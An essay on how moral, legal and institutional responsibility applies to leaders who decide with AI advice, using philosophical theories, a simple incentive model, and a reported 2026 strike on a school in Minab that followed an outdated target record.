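# Moral responsibility for decisions that commanders, executives and political leaders make with AI advice

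## Decisions made with AI advice, and what responsibility means

Commanders, company heads and political leaders now make some of their decisions with advice from artificial intelligence. The software, called a decision-support system, gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action. A person, the decider, formally makes the decision and has the authority to accept or reject the recommendation. When the decision does harm, people want someone to answer for it, and they usually turn to the decider. Whether that is fair depends on what the decider knew and controlled, and on what people mean by "responsible". Two relevant events from 2026 are a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and a Delaware judgment on a chief executive who had followed a chatbot's plan.

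An invented case, in three versions, helps distinguish the meanings of responsibility. A general has one evening to approve a list of forty targets, which an AI system has drawn from more records than any staff could read. The list includes a clinic that an out-of-date database entry still records as a barracks. A chief executive in the same position has to approve a plan to dismiss three hundred employees, in which the system has scored people on sick leave as unproductive. A minister likewise has to approve a rule that stops benefits for households above a certain income, based on a system's analysis that counted one-off back payments as regular earnings. Each reads a summary, finds nothing wrong and signs.

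British defence project teams work through a similar case in *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training card made with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A commander approves an urgent strike that an AI system recommended based on flawed data, and many civilians die. The teams have to say whether responsibility lies with the officer who approved the strike or the developers whose system miscalculated. They could reasonably give different answers for different senses of "responsibility".

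### The senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these senses of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship because he got drunk every night. Doctors judged him sane and therefore responsible for his actions. He held the winter storms responsible, but the courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to decisions and accidents that involve AI, and keeps four senses: causal, role, legal and moral.

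Causal responsibility is the widest of these. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The general's signature is a cause by this definition, since the outdated record and the missile crew's obedience would not have destroyed the clinic without it. The clerk's failure to update the record and the system's output are causes too. Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because she has had a heart attack causes an accident but may be entirely innocent.

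Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with an office, which a leader has before anything goes wrong. The general must take care over what he strikes, and the minister must make sure that her department's rules are lawful. Porter and colleagues add that such duties can be badly assigned. A duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If nobody could verify forty buildings in an evening, whoever gave the general that task also owes an explanation.

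Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a person can be punished or made to pay. Criminal liability normally requires a guilty act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. But liability does not always match fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, cites an English offence of being found drunk in a highway, which a man commits even if police officers carried him there. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust. Conversely, someone who carelessly breaks a vase deserves some blame but is not guilty of criminal damage in English law, which requires at least recklessness. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong.

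For commanders, executives and political leaders, the most important moral sense of responsibility is culpability, which means deserving blame because one did wrong with enough knowledge and control. Answerability is a weaker sense, the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. Duff gives the example of a driver who tells you that he has just hit your parked car. You would not blame him at once, but you would expect an explanation. You could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off, and blame him for the damage if he had no adequate reply. He might offer a justification (he swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (the steering failed, although he maintains the car well), but either reply admits that he did the damage. To deny responsibility altogether, he would need a stronger reply, such as that an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel.

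A general who says "The system recommended it" may have an excuse if he had good grounds to trust the list, but he seems unable to deny responsibility, because he signed. The excuse can also fail. A driver who never had the car serviced can't easily excuse a crash by blaming the steering, and a minister who never asked how the system arrived at its income figures is in much the same position. Duff also observes that in ordinary moral life people must answer even for accidents that were nobody's fault, so the duty to explain doesn't depend on proof of wrongdoing.

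*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a military court for the general, the board for the chief executive, and parliament for the minister. Publishing documents is not enough under this definition, because no particular body has to examine them. Some scholars count reporting and debate as accountability even without possible consequences, but Bovens disagrees because he thinks an official who risks nothing is merely providing information. He uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still secure redress.

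Many philosophers, following Gary Watson, use "accountability" to mean being properly open to blame, which is closer to culpability. The institutional meaning suits leaders better, because a minister may have to answer to parliament for an error that was not her fault, and may even have to resign over it. Using one word for both culpability and this duty to answer makes her situation sound like a contradiction.

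### The knowledge and control conditions

Philosophers usually set two conditions for culpability. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Coeckelbergh (2019) attributes both conditions to Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*.

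In one of Duff's examples, you are walking down a friend's hall when a child runs into you so hard that you stumble into a Ming vase and break it. You are not to blame, because you had no control over the stumble. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example in which the person lacks knowledge instead. John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John had full control of his finger but did not know what pressing the button would do. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or had missed a large warning sign above the button, his ignorance might be his own fault. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely.

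Philosophers disagree about how much John must foresee. Some require him to believe that Mary might break her arm, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The difference matters for people who make decisions with AI advice. A general may know that a few entries on any such list are wrong without knowing which. He then lacks the knowledge that the stricter view requires to blame him for the clinic, though he may have enough for the looser one.

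On a more radical argument, which the same entry traces to Michael Zimmerman, John is to blame for not knowing about the button only if he is to blame for some earlier act, such as discarding the booklet. He is to blame for that act only if he realised at the time that it was wrong. Few people realise this when they act, so if the argument is sound, most decision-makers who sign in good faith are innocent. Critics reply with cases such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. She seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed her mind. The reply seems persuasive for people in high office, whose duties include finding things out.

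Philosophers also disagree about what control requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza deny that a responsible person needs alternatives. They say he needs "guidance control", which means that the process that produced the act was his own and was responsive to reasons. The general plainly had the power to cross out the clinic, but for Fischer and Ravizza it matters whether his way of going through the list would have led him to cross out an entry if he had good reason to. If he would have signed any list, that power did not give him guidance control. He may still be to blame, however, for reading lists in that way.

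Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, turns the two conditions into practical requirements for military teams that work with AI. To be blameworthy, a person must understand the situation, be able to intervene, and have autonomy over the decision. A badly informed person escapes blame unless her own actions kept her uninformed. Devitt also separates recklessness from negligence: a reckless person foresees the harm and does nothing, while a negligent person never considers it. So a general who knows that the database is out of date and signs anyway is reckless, and one who signs without considering its age is negligent.

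### Advice and autonomous action

Much of the philosophical writing on AI and responsibility concerns machines that act, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. When such a machine kills someone, its movements were not the act of any human, and some philosophers infer a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Zeiser (2024) points out in *Owning Decisions* that advice is different because a human is technically the final decision-maker. An automated air defence battery may complete an engagement without anyone intervening, within limits that people set beforehand, whereas a targeting system of the kind the general uses produces a list that has no effect until he approves it.

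AI advice can do a little or a lot of the decider's work. Some systems only sort information, for example by labelling an object in an image as a bridge or a truck, or by finding precedents in an archive. Others go further and rank targets by priority or employees by usefulness, or recommend one course of action. Still others draft the order itself, so the decider only has to sign. Devitt describes a similar progression in targeting, from systems that perceive and remember to systems that suggest who is meeting in a building and why, devise tactics, or break a goal into steps and check their own assumptions. The human's work changes at each stage, from looking again at a picture to check a label to auditing every step of a chain of reasoning before vouching for it.

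Zeiser argues that AI systems can carry value judgements into a decision even when they only sort or describe information and don't recommend an action. Devitt gives a military reason to agree. If engineers spend most of their time on categories of military target and little on protected objects such as clinics, the system's picture of a town will show too few clinics, however neutral it looks.

How the substance of a choice can leave the person who formally makes it is an old topic in economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a superior and a subordinate, both human. The superior learns the merits of the available projects with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort. The subordinate learns them with probability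 e. Her own favourite project would bring her a profit B, and his favourite brings her on average a fraction α of that. When she retains the right to decide, her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers those in which only he is informed and she approves his proposal unexamined. Her approval is rational because α is greater than zero, so his proposal is better for her than nothing, and a blind choice of her own could be much worse. His project prevails with probability (1 − E)·e. If she can inform herself about one decision in ten and he is informed about nine in ten, that probability is 81 percent, even though she has the right to overrule him every time. Overload and urgency both lower E, which raises the probability further.

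The general's evening fits this model well, but software differs from a subordinate in two ways. First, it has no career or comforts to pursue, but α still falls below one because its designers may have optimised it for something other than what the decider wants. Second, a subordinate in the model who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, whereas a ranking tool will usually return a ranking whether its data are good or bad. This makes rubber-stamping less safe than it is for the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

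Zeiser illustrates the moral side of the same shift with Susan, a recruiter. On her own, she would weigh diversity, team spirit and specialist skill in her own way, and her choice would express her judgment. But she uses a tool that ranks the applicants, and she cannot see how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, values she never endorsed have shaped the outcome, and the decision is to that extent less hers. Zeiser holds that this is true even if the tool happens to share her values, because she had no insight into the tool's values. The general's denial, which looked hopeless, regains some force here, because although he signed, the judgment about what counts as a barracks came from elsewhere. Leaders have always approved papers whose assumptions they never examined, but a human staff officer made those assumptions, and an inquiry could call that officer to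 answer for them.

Organisations also have a legal reason to keep a person's name on the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. An official who signs whatever appears on the screen may meet the formal requirement of such a rule but do little to serve its purpose.

### How far the practice has spread

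The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from armed forces. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude model, helped to generate and prioritise targets in the war between the United States and Iran. The commentary's estimate of about eighty-six seconds per targeting decision comes from dividing twenty-four hours by a widely cited figure of a thousand strikes. This assumes that decisions were made one after another, and several teams working in parallel would each have had longer. Still, it is hard to see how they could work at anything near that pace and carry out the review described in older targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike is lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise.

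The use of AI extends beyond target lists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), both instructors at the US Army's staff college, describe AI as increasingly embedded in military decision-making, from targeting assessments to risk management. They worry that commanders who keep deferring to it will lose the habit of judgment. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* directs project teams in the British defence ministry to a library of use cases that covers ordinary office work in logistics, personnel and planning. The Delaware judgment establishes that a chief executive has relied on a chatbot for a major decision, but not how many others have done so.

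According to the training card, responsibility for its invented strike is shared among developers, the military organisation and the commander, and commanders "must remain ultimately accountable". Both statements can be true, because a commander might owe a full explanation but deserve only part of the blame. But the card does not explain why a person must be held accountable when a government could compensate the victims and repair the system without doing so. Nor does it settle whether the person who signed can deserve blame if they knew and controlled as little as the general did that evening.

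## What societies gain from a person who can be blamed

If a government can compensate the families of the people killed in the clinic and correct its records without blaming the general, any reason to blame him must be that blame achieves something these measures do not. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several such benefits. Some require only a person the public believes is guilty, while others require a person who could have prevented the harm.

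### Resentment and condemnation

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, starts from how people ordinarily react to one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way, because resentment is a reaction to the attitude behind the injury. Strawson thinks that we demand a degree of goodwill from other people, and that we feel resentment when they seem to have withheld it from us, indignation when they withhold it from someone else, and guilt when we withhold it ourselves.

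On this account, whether the families should resent the general depends on how he went through the list. Strawson gives "He didn't know" as an example of a plea that can remove resentment, because the person may still have had as much regard for others as they could demand. Even if the damage is the same, the plea works for a general who studied the entries as closely as the evening allowed, but not for one who signed quickly because he wanted his dinner.

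Strawson contrasts these reactions with what he calls the objective attitude, in which we treat a person as something to manage, cure or train. We tend to take this attitude towards small children and people with severe delusions, and we can take it for a while towards anyone. While we take it, we can't resent the person or really reason with them. Someone who blames an offender still regards him as "a member of the moral community" who has broken its demands, and an offender who shares those demands may accept his punishment as deserved. If the army only reassigned the general and adjusted the procedure, it would be treating him as something to manage, and nobody would have asked him to face what he did to the families.

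Strawson argued partly against philosophers who justified blame solely by its usefulness in regulating behaviour. He did not deny that blame was useful, but he thought they had left out much of what people mean by blaming someone. McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who judges a practice by its results. The two readings may be compatible. Blame may influence people partly because they take it as a sincere response to what they did, and it might lose some of that influence if everyone regarded it as a technique for changing behaviour.

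In his 1965 essay *The Expressive Function of Punishment*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that punishment expresses a community's resentment and disapproval, whereas a parking ticket is a mere penalty. *Punishment as Language* (Primoratz, 1989) lists four things that Feinberg thought this expression makes possible. Authorities can disavow the act, refuse to acquiesce in it, vindicate the law it broke, and clear other people of suspicion by fixing the blame on the culprit. Feinberg's example of disavowal is a military pilot who fires on another country's aircraft over international waters. That country demands that the pilot's government punish him. By punishing him, the government makes clear that he had no right to fire and that it does not condone what he did.

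Compensation alone would not tell the families whether the government thought the strike was wrong, because it might regard such payments as a normal cost of operations. If it condemned the general's conduct on their behalf, they would know, but it might not have to punish him to do that. Hanna argues in *The Passions of Punishment* that resentment, indignation and guilt do not commit anyone to punishing, and that a person can feel all of them while believing that punishment is never justified. If Hanna is right, an official finding that the general approved the strike carelessly might be condemnation enough.

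### The wish for retribution

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) collects evidence that humans are natural retributivists, meaning that they want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when they end up worse off themselves. They also fit the punishment to the seriousness of the wrong and the offender's blameworthiness, and some who claim to favour deterrence behave like retributivists in practice. Danaher notes that penalties on the banks after the 2008 financial crisis did not satisfy the public, who wanted individual bankers and chief executives to suffer as well.

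Danaher argues that as robots take on more activities, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. The robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers may have neither intended nor foreseen the harm, and if a large team built the machine, each member's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the damage. This leaves what Danaher calls a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. He thinks this gap is much harder to fill than a gap in compensation, which the law can cover with insurance funds or by making someone pay without proof of fault.

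His argument concerns highly autonomous robots, and he sees no such gap when a machine is little more than a tool under human control. AI advice falls between the two. A person makes the decision, so the public has an obvious target, but it may want to punish that person more than he deserves. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires at least gross negligence. A general who never thought to ask how old the database was may have been guilty only of ordinary negligence. The number of deaths in the clinic doesn't change that, but it will increase the demand to punish him.

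Danaher worries that people will satisfy the wish to punish someone by finding scapegoats, and that if courts refuse to punish anyone, the public will lose trust in the law and some may turn to vigilantism. But he thinks opponents of retribution might get a better hearing if such cases became common. He also accepts that a strict retributivist has no grounds for complaint when no guilty person is escaping punishment. The strength of the wish helps predict how people will react to the general, but it does not show that he deserves the punishment they want.

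### Explanation and correction

People who blame someone usually begin by asking questions, and the answers can help prevent the next accident. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone to question. Software records can supply part of the explanation. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on military ethics, Filler (2026) uses the term "traceability" for investigators' ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached its output. He does not count this as accountability, which requires a human being. He also thinks AI systems may keep better records than people do under stress, which would make it easier to hold a commander to account.

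The log from the general's evening might show that he had the clinic's entry open for six seconds. It would not show whether he thought six seconds was enough, or whether he had asked for another day and his superior had refused. He could tell an inquiry, which might then recommend better training in the first case or a change to the superior's orders in the second.

To get an explanation, an inquiry needs the general to be answerable, not culpable. It could promise not to punish him and still get his explanation. The explanation might even be better, because someone who expects punishment has good reason to say as little as possible.

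### Making the decider careful

A person who expects to suffer for a mistake has a reason to look for it beforehand. A simple model shows how far this reason goes. Suppose that checking a recommendation costs the decider c in time and effort. The recommendation is wrong with probability p, a check catches the error with probability d, and an uncaught error does harm H. Through blame and punishment, the decider bears a share s of that harm. A check prevents harm worth p·d·H on average, but it saves the decider only s·p·d·H. A decider who considers only his own costs will therefore check when

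c < s·p·d·H.

Suppose a decider can check AI advice at a cost of 4. The advice has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a check catches half of such errors, and an uncaught error does harm worth 1,000. A check then prevents harm worth 10 on average, so society gains 6 from it. The decider will check only if he expects to bear more than 40 percent of the harm, after allowing for the chance that nobody traces it to him. If he would bear 60 percent but investigators reach him only half the time, his expected share is 30 percent and he signs without checking.

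As the advice improves, checking becomes less worthwhile. If p falls to 0.5 percent, a check prevents harm worth only 2.5, which is less than the check costs, so society is better off without it. A punishment severe enough to raise s above 1.6 would still make the decider check, at a net loss to society of 1.5 each time. The decider might also be mistaken about p. If he believes p is 0.5 percent when it is actually 2 percent, he won't check even if he expects to bear the entire harm, because the threat of blame gives him no information about the true figure.

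The model is least encouraging where a decider cannot see how the system arrived at its advice, because d is then low. With c at 4 and H at 1,000, the share he must bear before he will check rises steeply:

| Chance the advice is wrong (p) | Chance a check catches the error (d) | Average harm a check prevents | Share the decider must bear (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10 | more than 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 2.5 | more than 1.6 |
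| 2% | 10% | 2 | more than 2 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.2 | more than 20 |

As d approaches zero, the share grows without limit, and at zero no amount of blame gives him a reason to check. Even though an error could ruin him, the only useful thing he could do would be to refuse the advice altogether.

So far the decider suffers for an uncaught error whether or not he checked. If an inquiry instead excuses anyone who can prove that he checked, any check, however poor, lets him escape his whole expected burden of s·p·H. With s at 0.4 and p at 2 percent that burden is 8, so he will accept a burden of 4 to make a check that catches nothing. This may be how some organisations end up with long checklists that protect only the staff who fill them in. The inquiry can avoid the problem by asking whether a check was worth making. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test of this kind in a 1947 American case about a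 barge that sank. Under his test, a person is negligent if the burden of the precaution he omitted would have been less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

The model does not require moral condemnation, since a fine could also make the decider bear a share of the harm. A fine may be easier to accept than condemnation when nobody was at fault. According to *The Expressive Theory*, a set of Pomona College course notes, Feinberg's theory explains why people tolerate fines, but not imprisonment, without proof of fault.

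Disgrace can deter people in a way that an equal material loss does not. Primoratz, discussing the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, imagines a thief deterred by the prospect of six months in jail, and asks whether he would be equally afraid of an illness that confined him for as long and cost him as much. Presumably he wouldn't be. A chief executive may likewise fear disgrace more than a fine they could easily pay.

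### Conscience, guilt and regret

The decider in the model considers only the consequences for himself, but a conscientious decider also cares about harm to strangers. Suppose she gives such harm a weight of 0.3 and expects to bear another 0.2 of it through blame. The total of 0.5 is enough to make her check under the original numbers, though the prospect of blame alone would not have led her to. Her concern for strangers also gives her a reason to check when nobody will ever trace the error to her.

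Conscience probably makes her checks better too. Someone who worries about who might be in the building will telephone a person who knows the town, while someone who wants to protect himself needs a record that he looked at the entry. So conscience can raise d as well as s, and it gives her a reason to refuse a recommendation that she can't check. An organisation should therefore want someone in the post who is conscientious as well as punishable.

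Filler makes a similar argument about war. He thinks that guilt and hesitation restrain violence, and he fears that commanders will escape both by treating an AI system's output as the real decision. The algorithm then becomes a "synthetic scapegoat", although the commander has as much authority as before. Filler connects this with dirty hands, the idea that a leader can be justified in doing harm and still be guilty of it. His argument is plausible, but guilt is an unreliable restraint. People have committed atrocities at close range with no machine to blame. Hesitation can also lead to deaths, and Filler himself says that a commander who avoids a more precise AI system to keep a clear conscience accepts avoidable harm.

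A person can also feel personally connected to a harm without being guilty of it. In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, however sorry the bystander is. Williams thought that this feeling often brings a wish to make amends. Other people will try to console the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily. Williams also thought that our idea of morality has to change once we admit that luck affects it.

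A general who checked the clinic's entry properly and was still mistaken might feel agent-regret. He might write to the families or ask to meet them, and that could matter to them in a way that a payment from the government does not. His regret would not entitle anyone to punish him for the strike. The army could make it easier for him to reach out by promising not to treat an apology as an admission of fault.

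### An employee paid to take the blame

If an organisation only needs someone to blame, it could hire a person for the purpose. Suppose the company planning to dismiss three hundred employees creates a post called head of AI decisions. The man who takes it earns a large salary and signs every recommendation. He has no staff, cannot see the data and may not reject any of the recommendations. Under his contract, the company will publicly dismiss him as soon as one of these decisions causes a scandal.

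Primoratz shows why punishing an innocent person might work surprisingly well. Stephen thought that punishment satisfies the public's hatred of the criminal, the sociologist Émile Durkheim that it strengthens social solidarity, and the philosopher A. C. Ewing that it teaches a moral lesson. Primoratz points out that punishment can do all of this as long as the public believes the person is guilty. Deterrence also depends on what the public believes. Jeremy Bentham wrote that it would be folly or cruelty to hang a man in person if hanging him in effigy frightened people just as much. Ewing argued that punishing an innocent person could only confuse and corrupt everyone, but Primoratz objects that this assumes the public would find out.

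The head of AI decisions is a living version of Bentham's effigy. As long as his contract stays secret, the company can dismiss him to satisfy the anger of the workers who lost their jobs, publicly condemn the decision, and clear his colleagues of suspicion. If the contract leaks, dismissing him does none of these things, because the company planned the dismissal from the start and so disavows nothing by it. The workers could still resent him, on Strawson's account, for taking money to sign papers he had not read, but they would have better reason to resent the executives who invented the post.

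Even while the secret is kept, he can't explain why the system scored people on sick leave as unproductive, because he had no part in the reasoning. He also can't improve the decisions. In the model, his d is zero, and his salary has already compensated him for being dismissed.

Meanwhile, the scapegoat's post gives the chief executive less reason to be careful. With the original numbers, a chief executive who bears half of any harm will check, because checking costs 4 and has an expected saving of 5. If the scapegoat absorbs enough of the blame to reduce that share to a fifth, the expected saving falls to 2 and the chief executive stops checking. Harm then becomes more likely, and society loses 6 on every decision.

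The company could make the post useful by giving the man time, access to the data and the right to stop a decision. He could then hesitate and refuse, and if he carelessly let an error through, he would have something to feel guilty about. Many real posts probably fall between these two versions. One way to judge a post is to count the recommendations its holder has refused and find out what happened to him afterwards.

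### The case against looking for a culprit

Some accident researchers regard the wish for a culprit as a bias. Once a board of inquiry has found the officer who signed, it may stop asking why the clinic's record was out of date, or why he had forty targets to approve in one evening. Feinberg counted it as a benefit that punishing the culprit clears everyone else, but this is a defect when others contributed to the harm. Danaher's evidence gives some support to the view that the wish is a bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to attribute events to an agent even when no agent caused them, which could lead people to look for a guilty person where there isn't one.

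Blame can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Suppose an analyst realises she passed an old record to the targeting system, although no harm came of it that time. If she reports the mistake, she risks blame, while other people get most of the benefit.

That benefit can be large. In the model, a decision made with a check costs 14 on average: 4 for the check and 10 for the errors it misses. If her report led to repairs that reduced p from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, each later decision would cost 5 on average without a check. That saves 9 per decision, more than the 6 that society gains from the check. An organisation that frightens its staff into checking may therefore lose more than it gains if fear also stops them from making such reports.

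Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have responded with an approach called just culture. Organisations that adopt it do not punish honest mistakes, so that people will report them, but they still punish recklessness and deliberate violations. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote the 2007 book *Just Culture*, shares the aim but doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between an honest mistake and a reckless one, because people judge conduct already knowing how badly it turned out. He thinks it matters a great deal who has the authority to draw the line. In later work he also wants organisations to ask who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. These questions take account of victims, whom a simple promise to blame no one would leave out.

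Just culture would not protect a reckless general, though it probably would protect a negligent one, at least if his negligence was not gross. But safety specialists designed the approach mainly for people such as pilots and nurses, who work under conditions that others have set. Commanders and chief executives often set those conditions themselves. A commander who orders his staff to approve forty targets in an evening has chosen how much checking they can do, so he can't easily call the result an honest slip.

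If his AI system gives no sign of where it is weak, however, he may never learn enough about the risk to be reckless.

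## How AI advice changes what a decider knows and controls

The hypothetical general approved a strike on a clinic because an outdated record listed it as a barracks. A similar mistake seems to have killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, when missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran.

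Most public knowledge of how the school became a target comes from officials who worked on an internal Pentagon inquiry and spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest version of their account is in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Other outlets credit the same account to Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation. The officials said that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the school and that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon still had not released them on 26 November, when O'Connor's *How Trump's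 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reviewed the case. Publication could change some of the details below.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, gives at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. In March the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168 (OHCHR, 2026). Iranian officials said more than 175 children and teachers were killed, according to Reuters (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026).

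### From an old record to a target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a Revolutionary Guard base as a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers near the building had disappeared, and that the site had gained three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the site to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that conducted the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The surrounding land could have been part of such a base without the school being a military building.

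The people who kept the record controlled it, and the images could have given them the knowledge they lacked. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The analysts may have had too much to do. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, relaying CNN, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. An analyst with a long backlog has less control over the record than the job description suggests. But the fence had been up for about ten years, so the rush in February explains only why they missed the last chance to correct the record.

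One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The analyst had some of the relevant knowledge, though the officials' account does not establish that the analyst recognised a school. But the analyst apparently lacked control, since a note in that system could not change the target record. Commanders could have removed the site from the list but never received the note. Whoever left the two systems unconnected had more control over this failure than the analyst or the commanders, and also had some warning of the danger, since The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes ten or twenty years old.

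The site then entered Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone footage. Google worked on it first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The current system combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. The system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters.

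The school's site already had the wrong classification when someone entered it into Maven along with other potential targets. Nothing in the officials' account suggests that Maven misread a photograph of the school. The classification alone gave the person who entered the site no reason to doubt it. Palantir's engineers had some control over how the software treated old records, but they probably knew nothing about this one.

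Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before Tehran could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. The school, under its old classification, was recommended as a target for the first day. Staff reading the list would learn that the target was important but not whether its classification was still true, although a high ranking may easily look like a sign that someone has checked. The staff could have asked for a recent image, so they had some control, but they lacked the knowledge that would have prompted them to use it.

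### Several reviews of the same mistake

The recommended site still had to pass through the kill chain, the military's term for the steps between gathering intelligence and launching a weapon. These steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express.

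A long series of reviews is reassuring only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If five people each had an independent even chance of noticing a false label, it would get past all of them about 3 percent of the time. If all five check the proposal against the same database entry, the extra reviews add no protection, and the label could get through every time. A lawyer who asks whether an army may strike a Revolutionary Guard facility can answer correctly and still approve a strike on a school, because the lawyer has the authority to object but lacks the fact that would justify objecting. The launch crew knows even less, and can do little except refuse an order that appears lawful.

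The imagery specialists have a weaker excuse. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a commercial satellite image from 2018 already shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. The age of the imagery therefore doesn't fully explain the error, unless the military's pictures were poorer or nobody looked at this part of them. *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (Newser, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that former military officials described the changes as subtle. The officials from the inquiry called the evidence clear. If the inquiry officials are right and the specialists had enough time to look, the specialists met the "should have known" form of the knowledge condition.

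Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

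The staff who made this assumption were wrong about the tool as well as the building, and their mistake about the tool gave them less reason to check the building. Whether they are to blame depends on where the assumption came from. If the training materials included a plain warning that Maven did not check the age of its data, the staff resemble John, who threw away the booklet before pressing the button. If an instructor told them that it did, the instructor is to blame instead. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was possible, though not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

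Civilian-harm specialists might also have questioned the classification, without relying on the database. They map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their units, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, which the officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and one might not have caught the error. The one remaining specialist could hardly have controlled a process that excluded the team. Hegseth controlled the staffing, and even if he had never heard of the school, he could have foreseen that fewer checks would let more errors through.

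None of this establishes that an AI chose the school unaided. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with AI's help. This was not a finding of the inquiry.

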